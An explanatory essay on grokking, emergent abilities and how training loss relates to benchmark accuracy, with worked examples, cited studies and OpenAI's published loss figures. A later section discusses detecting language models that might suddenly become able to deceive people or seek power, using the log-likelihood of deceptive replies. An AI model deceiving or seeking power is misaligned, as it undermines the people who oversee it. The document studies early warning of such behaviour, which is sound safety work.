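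Limited training data causes the delay, but the sharp drop in loss can occur even when data is plentiful. When Nanda and colleagues supplied enough training data, the gap between training and test loss disappeared, but both still dropped sharply partway through training.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that researchers usually derive progress measures of this kind from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nobody could have computed the restricted loss during the original run, because the five frequencies were not yet known. Nanda and colleagues also could not predict when the jump would happen, and finding the circuit took a lot of manual work on one small task.

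### Sharp changes in the loss itself

In other experiments, the weights changed gradually even though test loss dropped sharply. Google PAIR trained a small network to ignore distracting digits in its input. The test loss dropped sharply when weight decay removed the last weights connected to those digits, but most of the weights had been moving smoothly from the memorized solution to the general one. *Emergent abilities and grokking*, on the blog Windows on Theory, describes the same pattern in learning parity, which means deciding whether a set of bits contains an odd number of ones. Error rate and loss both fell abruptly, while the weights on the relevant bits grew more gradually.

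The clearest case against attributing the delayed jump to the accuracy metric comes from a method that uses neither a neural network nor gradient descent. *Emergence in non-neural models* (Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2024) applied Recursive Feature Machines to arithmetic modulo 61. In each round, the algorithm fits the training data exactly, measures which combinations of inputs most affect its predictions, and gives those combinations more weight in the next round. The training loss is therefore zero from the first round and cannot be used to track progress.

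For about eight rounds, test accuracy stayed near zero and test loss stayed flat. Accuracy then rose sharply to 100%. Mallinar and colleagues considered whether averaging the squared error over 61 possible answers was hiding improvement on the correct answer. They measured the error on the correct answer separately, and it closely followed the total loss.

Two internal measures improved from the start, at a nearly constant rate at first. One measured how closely the learned weighting of the inputs matched the regular striped pattern that solves modular arithmetic, and the other measured how closely it matched the final weighting. The second measure has to end at a perfect match because it compares the model with its own final state, but that doesn't explain why it improved steadily while the test loss was flat.

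In a similar run with modulus 59, the test loss started to improve around round 10, and accuracy jumped a few rounds later. Accuracy's cut-off could explain this lag, but not the flat period before it, which also appears in the loss.

### Measuring the delay and the sharpness

The delay is the time between two crossings of an accuracy target, so it depends on the target. Zhao notes that changing the target from 95% to 99% can change the result, and recommends also reporting continuous quantities. In the linear model with λ = 0.9, lowering the target from 95% to 68% shortens the delay from about 20,500 steps to about 13,600.

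There is no standard target for test accuracy when identifying grokking. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) uses 80% on a grammar test with two options per question, where chance is 50%. Beck and colleagues use 90%. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) proves for a simplified model that test accuracy can reach a certain level quickly, so a delay appears only for targets above that level. Whether a run counts as grokking can therefore depend on the target a researcher chooses.

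Sharpness needs a separate measure. Miller, Gleeson and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking*, fitted an S-shaped curve to training accuracy and another to test accuracy:

accuracy at time t = a × erf(s(t − t\*)) + b

Here t\* is the time at which accuracy is halfway through its rise, and s measures how steep the rise is. The constants a and b set the lowest and highest accuracy. The relative delay is the gap between the training and test halfway times, divided by the training halfway time. If training accuracy is halfway through its rise at step 100 and test accuracy at step 1,000, the relative delay is 9.

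Miller and colleagues applied this to the linear model and to a small network learning parity, where they lengthened the delay by adding irrelevant random bits to the inputs. In both cases, test accuracy rose less steeply when the delay was longer. This goes against the usual picture of a long wait followed by a sudden jump, but two simple settings are not enough to show that the pattern holds in general.

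In the linear model, the loss falls ever more slowly in absolute terms, so a student that reaches the cut-off later also crosses it more slowly. Miller and colleagues suggest that S-shaped curves, if universal, might point to a cut-off like the one in the linear model. An S-shape alone would be weak evidence for this, because a circuit that replaces memorization can also produce an S-shaped curve.

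A delay can also be clear in the loss and almost absent from accuracy. Ziming Liu's 2026 blog post *Grokking in loss doesn't necessarily imply grokking in accuracy* describes a small image classifier trained on 512 artificial images. Each image contained a blurred spot whose position determined which of ten classes the image belonged to. With little or no noise in the images, the test loss fell clearly later than the training loss. Accuracy showed only a small delay at a moderate noise level and no significant delay at the other levels.

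A likely explanation is that the network put the right class first on most test images well before it gave that class a high probability. With ten classes, an answer can be right at any loss below 2.30. The example shows that this can happen, but the runs lasted only 100 steps and the task was artificial, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

### Which parts the cut-off explains

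A cut-off affects when accuracy reaches a given level and how steeply it rises, and it can delay the rise in test accuracy after the test loss falls. It does not create the gap between training and test performance, which in the linear model comes from directions in which the training data barely varies. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) reaches the same conclusion using the model's uncertainty about what it has not yet learned. In a simplified model, this uncertainty peaks before accuracy reaches its target, but it peaks later on test data than on training data because the model learns slowly in those same directions.

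In modular arithmetic, the cut-off explains even less of the delayed jump. The test loss is flat or rising for most of the delay, and the network ends up computing its answers differently. A flat training loss doesn't rule out such a change, and Kumar and Sankaranarayanan report runs in which test accuracy reaches 90% while the training loss hardly changes.

Researchers still disagree about whether grokking is a phase transition, like water freezing, or a slow relaxation, like glass settling. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) argues that a delay and a sharp reorganization are not enough to tell these apart. It proposes to test for a transition by repeating the experiment at controlled sizes and checking whether the results rule out a smooth change.

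## Deriving an accuracy curve from a loss curve

In Levi and colleagues' linear model, an exact formula converts test loss into test accuracy. Most networks have no such formula, and their mean loss only narrows the accuracy to a range that is often too wide to rule out any value.

The lower end comes from the fact that a wrong answer has a loss of at least ln 2, or 0.693. If a share e of the answers is wrong, those answers add at least e × ln 2 to the mean loss L, whatever the right answers add. So e is at most L / ln 2, which gives

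accuracy ≥ 1 − L / ln 2

A network with K classes can reach 100% accuracy at any mean loss below ln K. At ln K or above, at least one answer must be wrong, but all the others can still be right. For example, ln 10 is about 2.303. On 1,000 ten-class examples, 999 right answers with a loss of 2.30 each and one wrong answer with a loss of 10 give a mean loss of 2.31.

| Mean loss, ten classes | Lowest possible accuracy | Highest possible accuracy |
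| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 98.6% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 86% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 57% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 100% |
| 0.7 to 2.3 | 0% | 100% |
| above 2.303 | 0% | just under 100% |

A loss curve that falls from 2.3 to 0.7 is therefore compatible with any accuracy curve, including one that goes down. The lower bound on accuracy becomes useful only when the loss is close to zero, and a low training loss does not put a lower bound on test accuracy.

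### Two models with equal loss

Suppose a ten-class model gives the correct class a probability of 0.4 on every example and splits the other 0.6 evenly among the nine wrong classes, about 0.067 each. A second ten-class model puts nearly all the probability on one class every time, and that class is wrong on a fifth of the examples.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Mean loss | Mean probability of correct class | Accuracy |
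| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First model | 100%, correct class at 0.4 | none | 0.916 | 0.40 | 100% |
| Second model | 80%, correct class at 0.99 | 20%, correct class at 0.0107 | 0.916 | 0.79 | 80% |

A run that moved from the second model to the first would gain 20 points of accuracy while its loss curve stayed flat. Switching to the Brier score would not help much, because it is 0.40 for the first model and 0.39 for the second if the second puts all its misplaced probability on one wrong answer.

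Temperature scaling does distinguish the two models. Dividing the first model's logits by a small enough number brings its loss arbitrarily close to zero, because all its answers are already right. The second model's wrong answers stay wrong at any temperature, so its mean loss stays above 0.2 × ln 2, or about 0.14.

It is tempting to convert a loss into an accuracy by taking exp(−L). For a single example this gives p, the probability of the correct answer. For a mean over many examples it gives the geometric mean of those probabilities, which is never larger than the ordinary mean. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which states that for a function that curves upwards, such as −ln, the average of the function's values is at least the function of the average:

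L = mean of (−ln p) ≥ −ln(mean of p), so mean of p ≥ exp(−L)

exp(−mean loss) equals the mean probability only if every example has the same p. Both models have a mean loss of 0.916, and exp(−0.916) is 0.40. The mean probability is also 0.40 for the first model, but it is 0.79 for the second.

For one-token answers, sampled accuracy equals the mean probability of the correct answer, so exp(−L) is a lower bound on sampled accuracy. But exp(−L) does not bound the accuracy of greedy decoding, which can be higher, as in the first model, or lower. On the Canberra questions, the loss was 0.80, which gives exp(−0.80) = 0.45, but greedy accuracy was zero.

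### Forecasting benchmark scores in two stages

Developers of language models want to predict a model's benchmark score before they pay for a large training run. The loss they can forecast best is the pretraining loss, which is the mean loss per token on ordinary text. (Perplexity is the exponential of this mean, so log-perplexity is another name for the loss.) A low loss on web pages doesn't guarantee a low loss on exam questions, so the bounds above don't carry over to the benchmark, and developers have to measure how the benchmark score varies with pretraining loss.

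Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, describe the usual procedure, which has two stages. One first trains a series of small models and fits a curve for loss against compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The curve is typically a power law with a floor:

L = E + A / C^α

C is the compute, E is the loss that no amount of compute removes, and A and α come from the fit. In the second stage, one fits a curve for accuracy against loss, using the same small models. Some teams use a straight line, accuracy = a + bL with a negative b. Others use an S-curve:

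accuracy = floor + (ceiling − floor) / (1 + exp(k(L − L₀)))

L₀ is the loss at the midpoint of the rise in accuracy, and k sets how steep the rise is. Meta forecast Llama 3's benchmark scores with an S-curve that used the loss on the correct benchmark answers instead of the loss on ordinary text.

The second stage, which converts loss to accuracy, can noticeably change the shape of the forecast. In the table below, E is 1.8, and every hundredfold increase in compute halves the loss above E. All three conversions give 62.5% accuracy at a loss of 2.4. On the line, accuracy falls by half a percentage point for each 0.01 increase in loss. The S-curves range from 25%, which is chance on a benchmark with four options per question, to 100%. The gentle one has k = 3 and the steep one has k = 15.

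| Compute | Loss | Line | Gentle S-curve | Steep S-curve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^16 | 4.20 | −27.5% | 25.3% | 25.0% |
| 10^18 | 3.00 | 32.5% | 35.6% | 25.0% |
| 10^20 | 2.40 | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 10^22 | 2.10 | 77.5% | 78.3% | 99.2% |
| 10^24 | 1.95 | 85.0% | 84.6% | 99.9% |

The steep S-curve produces a flat start, a jump and a plateau, none of which appear in the loss column. The line has no lower bound, so it predicts a negative accuracy for the smallest model. Because the loss can't go below 1.8, the line can't go above 92.5%, but that figure depends on the choice of a line, so it isn't evidence of a limit on the model's ability.

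The S-curve's k and L₀ are estimated from measured accuracies, but models near the chance floor barely constrain them. Suppose the small models reach losses of 3.0 and 2.7. The steep curve from the table predicts accuracies of 25.0% and 25.8% for them, while a curve with L₀ = 2.0 and k = 6.43 predicts 25.1% and 25.8%. A test of 1,000 questions couldn't distinguish the curves at these losses, because chance alone moves a score by more than a percentage point. At a loss of 2.4, however, the first curve predicts 62.5% and the second 30.3%.

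### Probability on the wrong choices

The conversion also depends on something that the loss on the correct answer leaves out. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, followed multiple-choice scores through each step of their calculation:

1. The model gives the correct choice a log-probability, out of everything it could have written.
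2. Taking the exponential turns this into a probability.
3. Dividing by the total probability of the listed choices gives the correct choice's share among them.
4. The answer counts as right if this share is the largest.

The third step also depends on the probabilities of the wrong choices. Suppose the model gives the correct choice a probability of 0.02 and three wrong ones 0.01 each. The correct choice has 0.02 / 0.05, or 40%, of the total probability of the four choices, and the model answers correctly because that is the largest share. Later in training, the correct choice has a probability of 0.06, one wrong choice has 0.08, and the other two still have 0.01 each. The loss on the correct choice has fallen from 3.91 to 2.81, but its share has fallen to 37.5% and the model now picks the wrong choice with 0.08.

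Schaeffer and colleagues scored five families of open models on twelve benchmarks. The families included many checkpoints saved during training, so the results apply directly to training curves, unlike those of their 2023 study of emergence. They estimated the compute behind each checkpoint as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. For each question, they then calculated how strongly the score correlated with compute across a family.

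On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the correct choice. After the division in step 3, only about 40% did. Converting the shares to accuracy lowered the correlations further. The other benchmarks followed a similar pattern. The full ordering of metrics from most to least predictable held in 82% to 90% of the combinations of benchmark, model family and way of summarizing the correlations, depending on the type of correlation.

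Replacing accuracy with the Brier score restored almost no predictability, although the Brier score had smoothed out the jumps in LaMDA's results. A metric can be continuous and still be hard to predict. The Brier score has no cut-off, but like accuracy it depends on the probabilities of the incorrect answer choices, and predictability has already dropped by step 3.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that fluctuations in the probabilities of the wrong choices don't cancel out over a whole benchmark, because the effect of moving probability from one wrong choice to another depends on whether either was nearly as probable as the correct one.

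The paper suggests forecasting the probability of each wrong choice on each question separately. The probabilities of right and wrong choices tended to rise together as compute increased, which gives forecasts some regularity to rely on. But at a given probability for the correct choice, the probability on wrong choices varied by several orders of magnitude, and the paper leaves the forecasting to others.

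On one multiple-choice task in Wei and colleagues' 2022 paper on emergent abilities, the average log-probabilities of the correct and incorrect answers both rose slowly with scale, and they separated only at a little over 10^22 operations. Before that point, the loss on the correct answer was falling, but the difference between the two log-probabilities, on which the margin depends, hardly changed.

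Wei and colleagues attribute the joint rise to larger models giving fewer extreme probabilities, which strongly affect an average of logarithms. If a model assigns probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.5 to the correct answers to two questions, its mean loss is 4.95. If a larger model assigns them 0.01 and 0.3, its mean loss is 2.90, even though the mean probability has dropped from 0.25 to 0.155. The loss fell because the larger model was less wrong about the first question, and a model can do that without getting closer to answering it correctly.

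### How often the fitted curves work

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) examines how often the second stage has a simple form. It revisits 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues, looking for a linear relation between the task score and a simple transformation of the loss, such as its exponential. The fit was close on 18 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, as the loss fell, scores got worse, rose and then fell, followed a noisy trend, showed no trend, or rose suddenly.

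The 39% may understate the share of tasks on which loss is informative. Accuracy that jumps suddenly can still be a function of the loss, but a line fits that function badly, and it is hard to extrapolate from results below the jump. Some flat results also come from testing a narrow range of models. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one collection of models but a visible one in another that covered a wider range of losses. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA went up and down in one study and improved cleanly in the other, but the two studies used different numbers of answer choices.

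The curve also depends on which text is used to measure the loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two web-based collections, C4 and RedPajama. When they measured loss on C4 text, both sets of models lay on the same curve for HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings. When they measured it on program code, the C4 models scored much better at equal loss, probably because RedPajama contains far more code, which lowers the loss on code but does little for everyday common sense. On CoQA, a test of conversational questions, changing the text used to measure the loss reversed which training collection looked better.

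Krajewski and colleagues at Apple tried leaving the loss out altogether. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted accuracy directly to compute:

−ln(accuracy) = A / C^α

This has the same form as Hu and colleagues' formula for pass rates, but uses compute instead of model size. For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1. A score of 40% with four options becomes (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.2. If every hundredfold increase in compute halves −ln of the rescaled accuracy, two such increases raise the score from 40% to 59% and then to 75%.

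They fitted each method to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 operations and predicted runs up to 6.7 times larger.

| Method | Mean relative error in predicted accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Direct power law | 2.0% |
| Direct curve with one bend | 2.7% |
| Two stages, S-curve | 6.4% |
| Two stages, line | 6.7% |

Krajewski and colleagues blame compounding errors, since the second curve may amplify an error in the predicted loss. The steep S-curve from the earlier table maps a loss of 2.40 to 62.5% accuracy and a loss of 2.35 to 75.9%, so a 2% error in the loss produces a 13-point error in accuracy. With the gentle curve, the same error in the loss produces a 3-point error in accuracy.

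The paper's averages suggest that compounding is not the full explanation. The two-stage methods also fitted the smaller training runs somewhat worse, which suggests that their curves were badly chosen too. The 2.0% figure probably makes the direct power law look more accurate than it is. Elsewhere the paper reports that its error averaged 4.7% over all twelve benchmarks, with 9.7% on school mathematics and 13.4% on one of the programming tests.

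The direct method still builds in a floor and a ceiling. It also fails near the floor, so Krajewski and colleagues left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance. It avoids a second fitted step, but it doesn't help much with turning an existing loss curve into an accuracy curve, because it doesn't use the loss curve.

In the same paper, an S-shaped function of the loss explained more than 95% of the variation in benchmark accuracy across models trained with one recipe. Other continuous scores did about as well. This result is compatible with Schaeffer and colleagues' seemingly conflicting results on single questions if the curve for a whole benchmark is fairly regular once measured, while the curve for any one question is not.

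### Holding the training data fixed

Most of the failures above involve a change in the data, the task or the way of testing. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found in 2025 that models with the same pretraining loss have the same abilities if they learned from the same data. This held across changes in model size, training settings, architecture and even the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) call this perplexity-capability correspondence and assume it holds without retesting it.

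If accuracy is a fixed function of loss for a given dataset, a team can measure that function with models that take little compute to train, then apply it to any other model trained on the same data. This works only over the range of losses that the measured models reached, which limits its use for forecasting. The correspondence doesn't determine the function's shape at lower losses, so it is compatible with Du and colleagues' proposal that some abilities appear only below a particular loss. Lourie, Cho and colleagues note that the abilities can be hard to know in advance.

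The choice of training data strongly affects benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), another study from Apple, ranked web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and trained models on the most similar ones. Across more than 500 training runs, these models reached the same average accuracy as a strong baseline with about half the compute. They improved on nine of ten tasks, but models whose data was selected to match the standard benchmarks lost some broader ability.

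These comparisons are at equal compute, not equal loss, so they don't directly test the correspondence between loss and accuracy. They do show why it is unsafe to apply a conversion curve from one dataset to another. According to the study, each dataset also has its own loss floor and rate of improvement, so a loss of 2.1 after training on one dataset may mean something quite different from 2.1 after training on another.

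### Reading ability from OpenAI's loss figures

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's pretraining losses since GPT-3.5, measured on held-out code from OpenAI's own codebase. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that this loss is the best guide to the overall course of AI progress and proposes it as a common measure for safety standards. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, notes that the loss doesn't measure success at tasks, but finds it fascinating that the loss still tracks perceived performance so well.

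*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a summary on overfeed.news, lists the main figures. By Jensen's inequality, each figure gives a lower bound on the average probability of the correct next token.

| Model | Loss | Mean probability of correct token, at least |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model with first groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
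| Window where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

The dataset bound is very weak here. At a loss of 0.68, it guarantees only that the top-ranked token is right at least 2% of the time, and at the other losses in the table it guarantees little or nothing.

The move from 40% to 47% does not in itself imply new mathematics. OpenAI observed the loss and the mathematics separately and then compared them. The loss may be a useful label for a stage of development, but predicting what the next stage will bring is a separate problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The forecast for the window around 0.69 has the same weakness, because it extends a pattern that OpenAI found after the fact, from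 only a few points.

The chart also contains a large-scale example like the two models with equal loss. As Mowshowitz reads it, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although they were released almost three years apart. In that time OpenAI's models became far better at solving problems, and Mowshowitz attributes nearly all of this improvement to later training stages and the shift to models that reason before answering. OpenAI acknowledges part of the issue in its post, noting that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, does not lower the loss.

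Some of the similarity could come from the measurement. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and loss per token depends on the number of tokens. If a file has a total loss of 250, the loss per token is 1.00 with a tokenizer that splits the file into 250 tokens and 1.14 with one that splits it into 220. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for this. The held-out dataset is also small, as OpenAI admits.

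The steepest part of the chart is the most recent. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data for the evaluation organization METR. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year from February 2026, about seven times as fast. A drop of 0.15, the distance from GPT-4 to the model with the mathematical results, would take nearly seven years at the old rate and about one year at the new rate.

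According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broad capability indices show no break in trend where the loss does. If ability were a fixed straight-line function of this loss, improvement in benchmark scores should also have sped up sevenfold. Three METR researchers suggested in December that models differ in how well they use many output tokens, which would affect a long answer but not the prediction of a single next token. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a format it reviews less thoroughly than its regular reports.

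Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much models' ability can change at a fixed loss. He took 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and measured the loss of each one's base model, correcting for tokenizer differences. He then used the base model's loss and the release date to predict each finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

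At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models as a group. About 52% of the yearly gain therefore remained when loss was held fixed, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. The result was similar whether loss was measured on code, web text or other material, which weakens the suspicion that OpenAI's chart mainly reflects a growing share of code in training. The estimate is rough because it relies on 19 models and a straight-line fit, and Ivanov is unsure whether it applies to the leading closed models.

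In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic by publishing the company's loss curve. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but stresses that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. This matters for Pachocki's proposal that companies agree not to pass certain limits, based on loss and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

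A limit on loss must also account for models whose loss is high for trivial reasons. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Its loss is infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, but it could still be as capable as any other model.

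## Whether a jump lies in the metric or in the model

Accuracy on a task can jump while the log-likelihood of the correct answers (the negative of the loss on them) rises smoothly. A cut-off in the scoring can turn that smooth rise into a jump. However, the two curves do not show whether the model itself changed smoothly, because neither measures what happened inside it.

### A debate about smooth log-likelihoods

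A 2022 post on the AI Alignment Forum used this inference to argue that researchers may be able to predict sudden new abilities. It examined seven BIG-Bench tasks on which performance rose sharply at a certain model size. On the same tasks, the per-character log-likelihood of the correct answer improved smoothly.

In the comments, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defended the inference. He thought forecasters should look at the smooth curves instead of accuracy, because the curves were good evidence of smoother changes underneath. To predict where accuracy will jump, forecasters also need to know what counts as success, how long the answers are and how much the logits vary. The normal model of margins and the formula p^L show why these details matter.

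The post did not give the log-likelihood value that was supposed to predict each jump. The pseudonymous writer gwern asked what those values were and made two other objections.

One objection was that a smooth curve doesn't rule out an abrupt change inside the model. Networks sometimes reorganize abruptly with almost no trace in the overall loss, and gwern cited the formation of induction heads and the learning of parity as examples. Anyone who concludes from a smooth curve that the jump comes from the metric is already assuming that networks only change smoothly.

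The other objection was that the post showed smooth log-likelihoods for tasks where accuracy jumped, but not for tasks where it stayed flat. If log-likelihood curves for the flat tasks are just as smooth, a smooth curve can't be used to predict which tasks are about to have a jump in accuracy.

Christiano replied that if accuracy and log-likelihood both improve, the natural guess is that the two improvements have a single cause. The overall loss can hide an event that matters only for a small part of the data, but here both metrics came from the same questions. He thought the underlying change on parity was smooth too, but conceded that a smooth underlying change may not show up in the loss and may not always exist.

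Accuracy and loss curves alone cannot show whether a jump lies in the metric or in the model. On the Canberra questions, accuracy went from 0% to 100% while the loss fell by only 0.02. Either a slow drift or a small abrupt event inside the network could cause this, and the plots would look the same at ordinary resolution. Christiano's guess is reasonable as a default, but gwern is right that it needs other evidence.

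Christiano also proposed an experiment in which someone who has not seen the large models' scores would try to predict them from the smaller models' log-likelihoods, the spread of their logits and the definition of success. He expected this to work. Hu and colleagues' HumanEval forecast later partly tested the idea, over a small increase in model size.

### Early warning of unwanted behaviour

The post was mainly about safety. If models can suddenly become able to deceive people or seek power, developers may get no warning and no chance to practise countermeasures. The post suggested measuring the log-likelihood of such behaviour in models that do not yet show it in their output. A rising trend would be a reason to worry, and researchers might test countermeasures early.

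After the objections, the post added a clarification that the trend can indicate whether a behaviour will eventually appear, but not when. This much weaker claim could help people decide which risks to study, but a developer couldn't use it to decide when to stop training.

Even the weaker claim has problems. The log-likelihood of a deceptive reply can rise simply because the model is getting better at writing coherent replies of every kind. Suppose the probability of a deceptive reply rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, while the probability of an honest one rises from 0.01 to 0.5. The log-likelihood of the deceptive reply has gone up by 2.3, but the honest reply has gone from 100 times as likely as the deceptive one to 500 times as likely. Comparing the likelihoods of the two replies would avoid this mistake.

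Another commenter asked what text researchers would score to measure an ability such as hacking a graphics processor's firmware. Unlike an exam question with a known answer, a complex plan can take many forms, so a model could become able to carry one out without assigning a higher probability to the particular version that researchers wrote down.

A flat trend can also mislead, because the prompt may fail to bring out the behaviour. The thread cited Google's PaLM models on Web of Lies, a BIG-Bench task on which guessing scores 50%. Models of every size scored about 50% with ordinary prompts, but when prompts made them reason step by step, accuracy rose with model size from about 45% to nearly 100%.

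Later work has not filled the gap. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, nearly all the evidence that internal changes give early warning is retrospective, like the progress measures for grokking. The survey describes one forecast, which uses the probabilities of harmful outputs. The highest probabilities in a small sample of queries follow a predictable trend as the number of queries grows, and this trend can be extrapolated to as many as a thousand times more queries. The forecast estimates how a given model will behave in wider use, not how a larger or longer-trained model will behave.

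### Continuous is not the same as gradual

A more direct test is to replace accuracy with a continuous metric and see whether the jump remains. A metric is continuous if a small enough change in the weights changes it only slightly. Such a metric has no cut-off, but it can still rise steeply. A curve is gradual if its rise is spread over a long stretch of training.

Suppose the probability of the correct answer grows tenfold every thousand steps, from 0.0001 to nearly 1 over 4,000 steps. The log-probability rises by 2.3 every thousand steps, so its graph is a straight line. The probability stays at or below 0.1 for the first 3,000 steps and makes about 90% of its rise in the last thousand. Both metrics are continuous, but only the probability seems to jump. Two researchers who each replaced accuracy with a continuous metric could therefore disagree about whether the same model improved suddenly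 or steadily.

If a jump disappears when the same outputs are scored with a new metric, the old metric was enough to produce the jump from those outputs. This doesn't prove that the model's internals changed smoothly or that the new metric measures the same ability.

If the jump still appears under a metric without a cut-off, the cut-off is not its only cause. Training may have reorganized the model, but the new metric may also be steep in that range, or the optimizer may have started taking larger steps. Learning can also speed up by itself, as when a useful circuit strengthens the gradient that makes it grow. This growth is smooth from step to step but can look like a jump over a whole run.

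### Exam scores that stay at chance

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. About every 43 billion tokens, they tested a checkpoint on twelve benchmarks. They plotted the scores against pretraining loss instead of model size.

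Scores improved from the start on eight benchmarks, but on the other four they stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then climbed. Those four were MMLU, a large set of English exam questions, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and the GSM8K math word problems in both languages. All three model sizes began to score above chance at about the same loss. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on at most 500 billion tokens each, which stayed close to chance on all four benchmarks.

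They then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics, the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score. The probability had the same turning point as accuracy. The Brier score also improved faster below a loss of 2.2, but it had already been improving at higher losses.

Du and colleagues argue that this earlier improvement was not progress in answering the questions. The table applies a version of their example to two models that ignore the question, on a test where each of the four answer letters is correct equally often.

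| Probabilities for A, B, C, D | Accuracy | Mean probability of correct choice | Brier score | Mean loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 25% | 0.25 | 1.44 | 3.46 |
| 0.25 each, ties broken at random | 25% | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.39 |

A model that moves from the top row to the bottom one has learned nothing about the questions except not to favour A, yet its Brier score halves and its loss falls by more than 2. On such a test, a Brier score is evidence of knowledge only when it drops below 0.75. The loss column shows the same problem for the 2022 post, because a smooth rise in log-likelihood can come entirely from better-calibrated guessing.

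Du and colleagues apply the argument to the four LaMDA tasks where Schaeffer and colleagues had removed the jumps by using the Brier score. They suspect that the published scores were divided by the number of answer choices. If so, guessing would score between 0.16 and 0.25, depending on the task, and only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing. The smooth improvement among the smaller models would then be the kind shown in the table.

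Du and colleagues' result is better described as a bend than a jump. In their formula, performance is zero when loss is above a threshold and rises as loss falls below it. On their plots, performance climbs gradually once loss passes the threshold. The unusual feature is the long flat stretch before the threshold.

The cause of the flat stretch is less clear. Du and colleagues suggest that the four benchmarks are harder than the other eight. On MMLU, a model also has to learn to answer with a letter, and it may know some of the content before it can. That cannot explain the flat stretch on GSM8K, which has no answer letters. But Du and colleagues rescored only the two exams, so the flat stretch on GSM8K could still come from scoring multi-step answers by exact match.

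### Grammar learned in a short window

Grammar tests allow a closer comparison, because accuracy on them depends on a single continuous quantity. BLiMP is a collection of 67 English tests with 1,000 sentence pairs each. One sentence in each pair is acceptable and the other is nearly identical but wrong, as in "Raymond is selling this sketch" and "Raymond is selling this sketches". A model is right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. The natural continuous metric is the log-likelihood margin, the log-probability of the acceptable sentence minus that of the other.

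*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* reports both for five of the 67 tests during the first 2,000 training steps of a 60-million-parameter language model. The table shows two of these tests, one on agreement between determiners and nouns (as in "this sketch") and one on sentences beginning with "there is". Accuracy is in brackets.

| Step | "This sketch" | "There is" | Training loss |
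| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | −1.87 (21%) | +1.20 (59%) | 7.59 |
| 200 | −2.34 (17%) | +1.73 (64%) | 6.78 |
| 300 | −1.61 (28%) | +0.99 (52%) | 6.12 |
| 400 | −0.82 (44%) | +1.21 (54%) | 5.59 |
| 500 | +0.23 (70%) | +1.65 (60%) | 5.44 |
| 600 | +0.57 (72%) | +1.77 (60%) | 4.91 |
| 2,000 | +3.12 (90%) | +4.03 (82%) | 4.00 |

In "this sketch", the largest gain in accuracy between consecutive checkpoints, from 44% to 70%, coincides with the largest gain in the mean margin. Accuracy was not hiding a long earlier rise in the margin, which even got worse between steps 100 and 200 while the training loss fell by 0.81.

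The "there is" test is less informative. Its margin and accuracy barely changed between steps 200 and 600, although the training loss fell by almost 1.9. Accuracy on the harder examples typically reached 80% around step 1,100, which is between the table's last two rows, so the table cannot show whether the margin rose in the same few hundred steps.

The researchers chose the five tests because accuracy on them started low and later reached at least 80%, so the results don't show how often grammar is learned this way.

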